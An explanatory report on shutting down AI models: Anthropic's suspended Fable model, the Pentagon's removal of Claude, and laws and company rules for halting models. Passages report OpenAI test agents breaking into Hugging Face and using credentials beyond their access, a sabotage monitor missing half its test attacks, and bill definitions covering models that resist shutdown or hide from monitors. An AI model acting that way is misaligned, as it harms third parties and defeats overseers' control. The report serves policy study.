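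| 1:00 pm | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the export-control directive |
| 8:50 pm | Claude's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:26 pm | Amazon announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access through its cloud service |
| About 10:00 pm | Users have lost access to Fable |

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports the first two events and the last. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the directive. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserve the two notices and their times. Both services copy companies' status reports.

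The shutdown probably took between three and a half hours and four hours and 40 minutes from the directive. The longer figure is safer for the complete stop, because a status notice shows only when it was posted, and Amazon may still have been cutting off its customers at 9:26. Colonial took only fifteen minutes, but that count starts with staff already at the controls, while Anthropic's staff first had to read a legal order and decide how to obey it. Anthropic's statement did not give the time of that decision, so it is unclear how long the technical work took.

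### Ninety minutes from when?

News reports often say that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, but they disagree about when the 90 minutes started. The Decoder counts from the written order, which would put the deadline at about 6:50 pm. Axios' source at Anthropic said the ultimatum came in the 1:00 pm phone call, which would put the deadline at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the order arrived. Herrera and Nolan also put the deadline before the export controls. The earlier deadline is more likely, particularly since The Decoder was partly summarizing Axios' reporting.

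Either way, Anthropic missed the deadline. It got several hours of informal warning, then an order that took effect immediately.

Accounts differ on how much Anthropic understood during those hours. Anthropic's source told Axios that the officials who phoned gave no details of the threat. An official said the government had already spent hours that morning asking the company to pull the model. Someone familiar with the government's thinking added that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. If that is right, Anthropic had most of the day to halt Fable voluntarily and chose not to because it thought the jailbreak was minor.

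Later tests gave Anthropic some support. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable to demonstrate how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. An attacker who lost Fable could therefore have used another model. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert with whom it shared Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government had overreacted. Some other jailbreak might still have unlocked abilities that only Fable had, which is presumably what officials feared.

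### Cutting off everyone to exclude some

The government had barred access to the models only for foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone.

Ireland's health service had a similar problem in 2021, when it could not shut down one part of its network and leave the rest running. In both cases, an earlier decision about how to build the system meant that only the broadest halt was possible. A narrower restriction eventually worked for Mythos. After the government gave its approval on 26 June, Anthropic restored Mythos for a set of US organizations, while Fable stayed off. This was easier because Mythos had few customers and Anthropic knew who they were, whereas Anthropic said Fable was available to hundreds of millions of people.

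### What customers did without Fable

Those customers had used Fable for three days at most, so few can have built much around it. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout the halt, including Opus 4.8, its best generally available model until that week. Most people went back to what they had used the Monday before.

The suspension still annoyed some users. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration in the cybersecurity and tech industries. A writer at the technology site ServeTheHome had a software project "stopped in its tracks" because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at it. Three days was evidently long enough for someone to find work that the fallback couldn't do as well.

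The fallback then failed too. On 23 June, eleven days into the suspension, Anthropic began investigating errors across several of its remaining models at 10:19 am Eastern time (The Next Web, 2026). The outage lasted close to an hour and affected most models on nearly every Claude service (9to5Google, 2026). During that time, anyone who had moved from Fable to Opus had neither. A second model from the same supplier protects a customer against losing one model, but much less against problems at the supplier.

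Some customers may have left Anthropic altogether. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal website, used data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send work to hundreds of models from different companies. It measured traffic in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. In the last column, the figures for the first week and for 16–22 June are calculated from the other two columns.

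| Week in June 2026 | All traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's traffic (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8, before Fable | about 24 | 19.1% | about 4.6 |
| 9–15, Fable available until the 12th | 29 | 20.7% | 5.95 |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | about 5.7 |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 5.63 |

Anthropic's traffic was more than a fifth higher than in the week before Fable's launch, though its share was one and a half percentage points lower. The post instead measures from the week of the launch, when many people were presumably trying Fable out. Traffic fell by about 5% from that week, and the post concludes that Anthropic's business was shrinking while the market grew, and that the Chinese GLM models had taken the lost share.

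GLM also gained less share than the post reports. The post has GLM rising from zero in early June to 6.7% at the end of the period, but these weekly shares seem to count only the new model, GLM-5.2. The post's daily figures show an older GLM model already handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2% of the total. With both models included, GLM gained about five percentage points.

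Even that gain can't be attributed to the suspension. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, four days after Anthropic disabled Fable, at about a tenth of Fable's price, and would have attracted customers anyway. OpenRouter is also designed to make switching easy, so its users are among the least tied to any one model. The data are consistent with a modest loss of customers or none.

### A different Fable returns

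The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was back on Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer. Pingoru's *Is Anthropic down?* (2026) lists the suspension at 19 days, the longest Claude incident in its records for the year, compared with five hours for a typical incident.

Those 19 days were spent on negotiation and on training a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. There was no damage to repair, as there would be after a ransomware attack. The new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic admitted that it also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead.

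So users got back a somewhat different model. Days later, some complained that it refused basic biology questions and was more restricted in coding, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. A team that had built something around Fable in early June would have had to test it again, just as hospital staff had to check that a restored application worked. Users also complained that subscribers would soon have to pay extra for Fable. The suspension probably wasn't the reason for the charge, because Anthropic had always planned to introduce it after 22 June, as eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* explains.

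### The Pentagon tries to leave Claude

Removing Claude was a far bigger job for the Pentagon. In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to pass the department's security checks for classified work. Until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Claude summarized and sorted large amounts of information. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the magazine that it worked more like a chatbot than an AI agent and had no connection to weapons.

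The order to remove Claude came out of a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February the administration told the Pentagon to stop using Claude within six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred military contractors from using its products in their work for the Pentagon.

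This was a planned phase-out, not a halt. A source close to Palantir, the defence software company that hosted Claude on the secure networks, told Scientific American that installing a different model was easy. The harder work involved everything people had built on top of Claude.

Users who give up an AI model may also have to rebuild software that depends on it. Armed forces use Palantir's Maven Smart System to analyse intelligence and choose targets. In a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, two people familiar with the system said that it contained many prompts and automated sequences of tasks built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, so someone has to test the existing prompts with the new model.

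### Slow-rolling

Many of the people who had to carry out the order disagreed with it. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to automate tasks. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to do the same, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Developers were unhappy to lose agents they had built to search large collections of data. One official said colleagues were going back to Microsoft Excel for work Claude had been doing, and that they complied because "no one wants to end their career over this".

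These are anonymous accounts from people who liked the product, and Reuters could not say how common such delays were. But the chief information officer's reasoning would have made sense even to someone who didn't like Claude. If the order might be withdrawn within months, replacing the model at once would mean doing the work twice. Some contractors were considering how to remove Claude so that they could bring it back quickly.

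Security approval was a separate obstacle. Joe Saunders, the chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon moved much faster. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, as saying that about 90% of the move was complete by 10 September, six and a half months after the order. Saunders may have been describing the worst case, or officials may have shortened the usual process. Michael did not say what the 90% was a percentage of, and the remaining 10% could well have been the hardest part.

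Claude's regular users had learned which of its answers needed checking, and Kahn worried that people would keep looking for Claude's errors while its replacement made different ones. An organization that switches models in a hurry may therefore be least careful right after the switch, when it knows the least about the new model. Nothing public shows whether this happened at the Pentagon.

### Claude stays in a war

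The military was using Claude in operations against Iran while officials worked on removing it. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that on 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to something else. An expert quoted by Reuters thought the continued use was the clearest sign of how much the Pentagon valued Claude.

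Commanders' use of Claude in March is a sign of dependence, but perhaps not of enthusiasm. It broke no rule, because the order allowed six months to stop using Claude. No other language model was publicly known to be running on the classified networks when the dispute began, so commanders may have had to choose between Claude and doing the work by hand in the middle of a conflict.

It isn't clear when Claude left Maven. Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". In early June, however, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems. Both accounts can be true if Maven moved in June or July, or if it moved earlier than other systems. "Transitioned" may also mean only that another model had taken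 over the main work while Claude was still installed. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to make the departure look easy, so his "months ago" is weak evidence of when it happened.

On 5 October, 220 days after the February order, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products, according to the Korean news site iNews24. iNews24 adds that the department had aimed for the end of August and finished about two months late because Claude was in so many systems, but 5 October is only five weeks after the end of August. The deadline may also have been slightly later. TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) described the Air Force Research Laboratory's 1 September deadline for its contractors as earlier than the Pentagon's own. Hegseth's formal designation came in the first week of March, and six months from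 then would be early September, which would make the Pentagon about a month late.

### How much of the delay was dependence?

Those 220 days are weak evidence of how long a large organization needs to give up an AI model. Nobody at the Pentagon had reason to think that Claude was malfunctioning or that intruders had taken it over, so keeping it for another week seemed to carry little danger. If staff had seen it giving commanders false intelligence, they would surely have stopped using it sooner, even if that meant doing more work in spreadsheets.

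The order was also in doubt for most of the period. Anthropic challenged it in court, and on 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations against the company. The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but it blocked the president's ban across the rest of the government. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. People who expected Claude to come back had a reason to delay replacing it, even if replacing it would have been easy.

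Michael conceded that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model. He said it would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because another company might have overtaken Anthropic. The department now uses several suppliers, which should make the next withdrawal easier if staff build tools that can run on more than one model. If each team ties its work to its favourite model, the department will depend on several models instead of one.

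The government also gave fear of a sudden halt as a reason for leaving Anthropic. The appeals court majority took seriously Hegseth's argument about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The more an organization depends on a model, the more it has to worry that someone else can switch it off. Three months before the ruling, Anthropic's commercial customers had lost Fable in an evening, though in that case the government forced the company to cut off access.

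### GPT-4o comes back

Users sometimes get a withdrawn model back by complaining. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a transition period. Many people objected, including some who had used GPT-4o as a companion or confidant and found its replacement cold. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and it returned within days.

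A fallback has to provide what users wanted from the original. These users wanted its way of talking, which OpenAI would not have discovered by comparing test scores. The company had expected people to be happy with a more capable model.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people. Users protested again, but OpenAI did not reverse the decision. The notice may have helped, but so may the previous six months, during which most people had gradually switched to newer models.

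Neither removal was a safety measure, and OpenAI could give in to complaints in August because keeping GPT-4o a little longer did not appear to risk an emergency. A developer that withdrew a popular model because it was dangerous would face the same complaints, possibly before it could explain what was wrong.

### Can anyone measure dependence on AI?

The anecdotes show that people miss these models, but not how much work goes undone without them. To measure that, researchers need a case where some people lose access while similar people keep it.

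On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. It found that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the block and then recovered.

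A loss of half is startling when the tool was only four months old. Output recovered while the ban was still in force, and Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that more people used software to get around internet restrictions. Part of the loss may therefore have been time spent finding a way back to ChatGPT. Such software would not have helped Fable's customers, because Anthropic had switched the model off everywhere.

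A later version of the research, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), makes the 50% figure look less certain. It used a larger sample of more than 36,000 users and found that the effect of losing the tool depended on the programmer's experience. During the ban, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, perhaps because they had been losing time on bad suggestions, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since programmers in 2023 were copying snippets from a chatbot, while today's agents write and test whole programs.

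Ordinary outages offer another test, with the advantage that nobody chooses them for political reasons. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (2025), Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao examined share trading during ChatGPT outages. Trading volume fell, and fell more for companies that had just released news, which suggests that some investors were using ChatGPT to interpret it. But an outage of a few hours mostly tests whether people will wait. Investors can read the news that evening, whereas an organization that loses a model for weeks has to do the work another way or leave it undone.

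The Pentagon's withdrawal lasted long enough to show those effects, but the department has published no figures on them. The closest thing to a figure comes from an unnamed US official, who told Vincent in September that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. But the official was comparing more than the models themselves, and also complained that the Pentagon's unclassified AI service would not let staff build agents or connect it to their email. Those limits would have slowed the official down whichever company's model the service used.

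## Who may order an AI shutdown, and how quickly?

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI set a 30-minute limit for staff to check the most severe alerts from its monitoring software. The company expects staff who are paged to pause the activity unless they can establish in that time that the alert is false. It wants shutdown to eventually become fully automatic for severe problems.

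Most other plans and laws are vaguer about timing. They also differ on who may stop a model, how much evidence that person needs, and whether anyone has to consider the people who rely on it.

### Thirty minutes at an agent's speed

The rule changes what staff do when they are unsure. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff looked into an alert and let the evaluation continue. Under the new rule, the same uncertainty would be a reason to pause if the alert were in the most severe category. Staff who are paged can also end the experiment before the half hour is up, so they have the authority to halt research runs.

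The whole process can take more than an hour. OpenAI's technical report also sets a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after monitoring detects something concerning, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the same two steps. If each step takes the full 30 minutes, the order to pause comes an hour after detection, and staff still have to stop the model.

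The July attack gives a rough idea of what agents can do in that hour. Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 actions, which took place between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to its report as quoted by Schneier. That averages about 82 actions every half hour over just under 108 hours, but the pace varied a lot. The daily counts below are Hugging Face's, as listed in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), and the averages are calculated from them.

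| Date | Recorded actions | Average per half hour |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 88 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 24 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 160 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 81 |
| 13 July, to 14:14 | 1,130 | 40 |

At the 11 July rate, agents would take about 320 actions in the hour between detection and the order to pause. Most of the recorded actions failed, so this count doesn't measure damage, but one successful action with a stolen administrator's password can matter more than hundreds of failures.

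The rule would have helped on 19 July, when responders began stopping the evaluation five and a half hours after the alert. If OpenAI had treated that alert as severe, the pause would have come within an hour. The agents read the stored secrets and took over a machine after that first hour, so the earlier pause would probably have prevented both. It would still have come six days after Hugging Face cut the agents off, because the rule's deadline runs from the alert, and the alert came late.

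The deadline also doesn't cover how long it takes to stop a run. In September, an automatic shutdown failed and a run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI is building tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once, which its staff did not have in July. It is also working on ending evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't respond quickly. The platforms near Piper Alpha needed a similar rule to stop if they got no response.

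OpenAI wrote these procedures for research, where staff can usually rerun a test they paused by mistake. Its August plan sets no comparable deadline for withdrawing a model from customers.

### Other developers, and deployers

Anthropic has put more effort into testing whether its monitors can spot sabotage than into automatic shutdown, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Its monitors can flag suspicious behaviour, delay risky actions and alert a person. In a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from earlier in 2026, Anthropic described testing the monitor on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. The monitor caught eight attacks every time, 12 only sometimes and 20 never, so an automatic shutdown connected to it would never have responded to half of them. Anthropic designed the attacks specially for the test, so everyday misbehaviour may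 be easier to catch.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the main decision-making role to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". If the company could not make a model safe enough, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one, so users would have a fallback. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is mostly about approval before release, which it leaves to the company's governance bodies. Both policies suit decisions that executives can take over days or weeks. Neither named a person who could stop an agent outside working hours, or set a time limit for doing so.

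Deployers can buy their own shutdown switch. Axios describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. A hospital could use it to stop its own agent without waiting for the developer or taking the model away from anyone else. MuleSoft claims the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but July's agents repeatedly found credentials that nobody had meant to give them.

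### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut a model down, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company, through the director of CISA, to use that ability.

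The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, but only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The revenue requirement could exempt the newest models. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so Fable earned nothing in 2025. A regulator might avoid this by treating all Claude models as one technology, and the bill requires the Department to update its definitions every year.

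Under the bill, an incident counts even if it causes no harm when a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down, hides its actions from a monitor, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Unintended behaviour also counts if it kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. An agent that cheats on a customer's programming task is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, so a literal reading could require companies to report many trivial incidents, each within 15 days.

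The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began during a test of a model OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so lawyers could argue that the test was over once the agents were inside another company's systems, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing".

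*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, presents the bill as an answer both to that break-in and to the jailbreak that led the government to restrict Fable. The bill fits neither case well. The copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, which may be part of the reason. In Fable's case, researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, but nobody had reported deaths or large losses, and a model that a user has tricked is not obviously pursuing a goal of its own. The Secretary may give an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred", so the bill doesn't provide for a precautionary halt.

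An order must be proportionate to the incident, and could be as narrow as suspending one account. When the Department writes its rules, it must consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model down, disable one of its functions, or move work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. It must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but it could still decide to impose no such requirements. The section on emergency orders doesn't mention the harm a halt would do. An official following it would weigh how serious and immediate the incident was, but would have no explicit duty to ask who was relying on the model.

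The bill sets no fixed deadline for stopping. A company that receives an order must act "as soon as practicable" to preserve the model's weights, notify users and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill has no other procedure for lifting an order once the company has fixed the problem.

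Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company that barely meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so it could not afford to disobey for long. One that earns $20 billion a year from a model, or about $55 million a day, could pay the fine and keep defying the order, though the Attorney General could take it to court.

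In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, the newly elected chair of the House Democratic Caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control the House.

### Orders before the harm

A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government act earlier. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. This power would cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release, so it could apply to a research prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face. The House referred the bill to two committees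 on 23 July, the day Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced it (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

Under a bill drafted by Anthropic, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block an AI model, and no other agency or official could suspend one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Politico published the confidential text in October. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

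Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop than under the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's threshold for damage is ten times as high as the AI Kill Switch Act's, but unlike that act, its draft would let a court act before the damage happened. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, but not the part about courts. It had an obvious interest in the matter, since the Commerce Department had forced Fable offline four months earlier without going to a judge.

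### Europe, and an earlier attempt in California

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many kinds of work. The Commission can also request safety measures if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a company that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

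Before making a request, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the company and accept binding commitments instead. This step is optional, so the Commission could move quickly in an emergency, but the Article sets no emergency timetable. The Article also mainly covers models on the European market, so it probably wouldn't apply to a prototype that nobody outside the company could use.

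In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" and to describe in advance when they would do so. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed the ability to cut off the resources a customer was using. A developer shutting down a model would have had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and the narrower law passed in 2025, SB 53, has no shutdown requirement.

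| Rule | Who decides | Evidence needed | Time limit | Provision for dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rule | Staff who receive the page | A severe alert they cannot show to be false | 30 minutes | None for customers |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Homeland Security Secretary | An incident has occurred | "As soon as practicable" | Rule-writers consider backups and critical infrastructure |
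| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce Secretary | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | None reported | None reported |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal court | Foreseeable, imminent risk above set thresholds | None reported | None reported |
| Article 93 (in force) | European Commission | Breach of duties or serious concern about systemic risk | None fixed | None specific |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developer | Conditions in its own safety plan | "Promptly" | Developer considers critical infrastructure |

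SB 1047 put the duty to consider infrastructure on the company carrying out the shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act puts it on officials writing rules months in advance. These officials have more time to find out who depends on a model, but they can't know what its users will be doing when it is shut down.

### Should a government be able to order a halt?

The main argument for letting governments order a shutdown is that a company may keep running a model it should stop, because the company earns money from the model while other people bear much of the harm. A company can also be wrong about the danger, as officials believed Anthropic was about Fable.

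Officials will probably use an unsuitable law to order an AI shutdown if they have no suitable one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concluded that the Fable order most likely rested on a 2018 export-control law, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence. The government did not publish the order or its reasons. The AI Kill Switch Act would at least require a report to Congress and allow an appeal.

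Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut models down. Judging by the office's description, the poll isn't evidence that voters want the government to give the order, which is the more contentious half of the bill.

A government may know even less than the developer about who relies on a model, which is one reason for caution. The Commerce Department restricted Fable only for foreign nationals, but everyone lost access as a result. Officials may also use the power to order a shutdown against a company they dislike. Just Security noted speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Requiring a court's approval beforehand would guard against this better than an appeal afterwards, because customers may have moved elsewhere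 by the time the company wins.

That protection takes time, and governments are already slow compared with agents. The Fable order came about a day after Amazon's chief executive raised the alarm. At their average pace in July, OpenAI's agents would have taken about 3,900 actions in a day. A government order, with or without a judge, is therefore a poor way to stop agents that have already escaped. It is better suited to compelling a company that knows about a danger and refuses to act.

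### Automatic stops and false alarms

An automatic stop doesn't have to wait for a person to order it. Power grids have long used equipment that cuts customers off when the frequency falls too low. Frequency is easy to measure, but deciding whether an AI agent is misbehaving usually takes judgement. At OpenAI and Anthropic, another AI model makes the first assessment.

Even a good monitor will mostly raise false alarms if real danger is rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 90% of dangerous runs but also flags 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 runs, it would catch nine of the ten dangerous ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real. By the rule used earlier for hospitals, an automatic stop would be worthwhile only if stopping a dangerous run prevented more than about 110 times the harm caused by stopping a harmless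 one.

That is easy to believe when the stop pauses a single test that staff can restart the same afternoon, but much harder when it disconnects a model that thousands of organizations are using, some of them with agents halfway through a payment or a change to patients' records. Someone who wanted to cause disruption could also try to trigger the monitor.

Having a person check each alert, as OpenAI does now, prevents many needless stops but takes a lot of staff time. If staff spend half an hour on each of those 1,000 false alarms, they will use 500 hours to find nine real ones, and they may begin to assume that the next alert is false too. OpenAI's requirement to establish that an alert is false is meant to prevent this, but it relies on tired people applying the same standard to the thousandth alert as to the first.

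## What can AI shutdown plans take from these cases?

Besides a deadline for checking alerts, an AI shutdown plan has to settle who can order the shutdown, how users will hear about it, how they will work in the meantime, and what has to happen before anyone switches the model back on. The older cases suggest a lesson about each of these. Before applying a lesson, a planner needs to know whether the cases support it and whether AI is similar enough for it to hold.

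### Authority helps once someone sees the danger

Deciding in advance who can order a shutdown probably saves time, but only after someone has recognized the danger. Colonial's supervisor had standing permission to stop the pipeline, and staff had closed it a little over seventy minutes after finding the ransom note. Ireland's health service is a partial counterexample. Nobody there had agreed beforehand who could order a shutdown, but specialists decided on one during a call that began 34 minutes after staff found encrypted servers. FirstEnergy's operators had clear authority to cut off customers but mostly didn't know there was an emergency.

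Recognizing a failure is likely to be harder with AI. A ransom note leaves little doubt that something is wrong, but a faulty model may keep producing fluent, confident answers. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* contrasts such silent failure with the obvious breakdown of ordinary equipment. *Operationalizing trustworthy artificial intelligence in clinical and operational workflows* warns that clinicians may keep using such a system long after it has become unreliable. OpenAI's staff saw agents misbehaving nearly eight weeks before stopping them, and nothing published suggests that the staff were waiting for permission.

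An AI shutdown plan should therefore name a person on every shift who can order a halt, and list the signs that justify one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception. A developer that monitors its model's reasoning might be able to look for these. Deployers need triggers based on mistakes their own staff can see. A nurse can't see scheming, for example, but can notice that a patient summary leaves out a drug allergy.

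A deployer can stop only its own use of a model, and some deployers may struggle to do even that. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences, who spends a week looking for someone on staff able to override the hospital's AI scheduling system and finds no one. The story doesn't show how common the problem is. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, advises that staff who supervise a high-risk system must have both the authority and the technical means to deactivate it.

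Only the developer can stop the model everywhere, and it may also be the only one able to see that something is wrong. Suppose a fault spoils one summary in 10,000. A hospital group that produces 2,000 summaries a day would get a spoiled one about every five days and would probably treat each as an isolated mistake. Across 1,000 such groups, the fault would spoil 200 summaries a day. Deployers should therefore report serious errors to the developer even when they don't justify a local halt.

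### Telling thousands of users at once

During WannaCry, the NHS sent alerts to trusts that had switched off their email. Some Irish hospitals had no list of people to call, and Maersk's staff cut off their own desk phones. A rehearsal would probably have exposed these problems, because they become obvious as soon as people try to work without the network. But there is no similar organization with a well-rehearsed plan for comparison, so it's unclear how much time rehearsal would have saved.

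An AI developer may have to reach far more people. It can't telephone thousands of customers, but it could agree with them on an automatic warning that lets their software finish or cancel its current tasks. It could telephone only the customers for whom a halt could endanger someone. To identify them, the developer has to ask customers beforehand what they use the model for. UnitedHealth did not fully know what its customers needed even weeks into the Change Healthcare outage. If the model is already doing harm, the developer may have to stop it without warning.

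The people responding to the emergency may rely on the model. Hugging Face's staff used AI to analyse the attack on their systems, and had to find another model when commercial ones blocked their work. A hospital's IT staff might use the suspect model to search system logs or draft instructions for the wards. They should rehearse their response with the model switched off, and have a different tool ready for any task they can't do without AI.

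### A fallback that everyone else may want

The evidence that a fallback reduces the harm from a halt is stronger than the evidence that it makes people more willing to order one. During their halts, the Co-op's tills kept working and Norsk Hydro made some of its metal by hand. But UnitedHealth and JLR halted their systems even though many people who depended on them had poor alternatives. The best evidence that people put off halts comes from planned ones, such as the updates that many NHS organizations skipped because they were worried about downtime.

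Unlike a pipeline company, which can't keep a spare pipeline for emergencies, AI users can often switch to an older model or a competitor's within minutes, as most of Fable's customers presumably did. An AI shutdown plan should include one alternative model that is tested and ready, preferably from another developer.

If a leading model stopped, thousands of organizations might turn to the same few competitors the same day, and those competitors may not have enough spare computing power for all of them. A deployer could reduce this risk by paying to reserve some. Switching may also be difficult in other ways. Two-thirds of surveyed hospitals found it difficult to switch away from Change Healthcare, even though they were moving a well-understood billing service.

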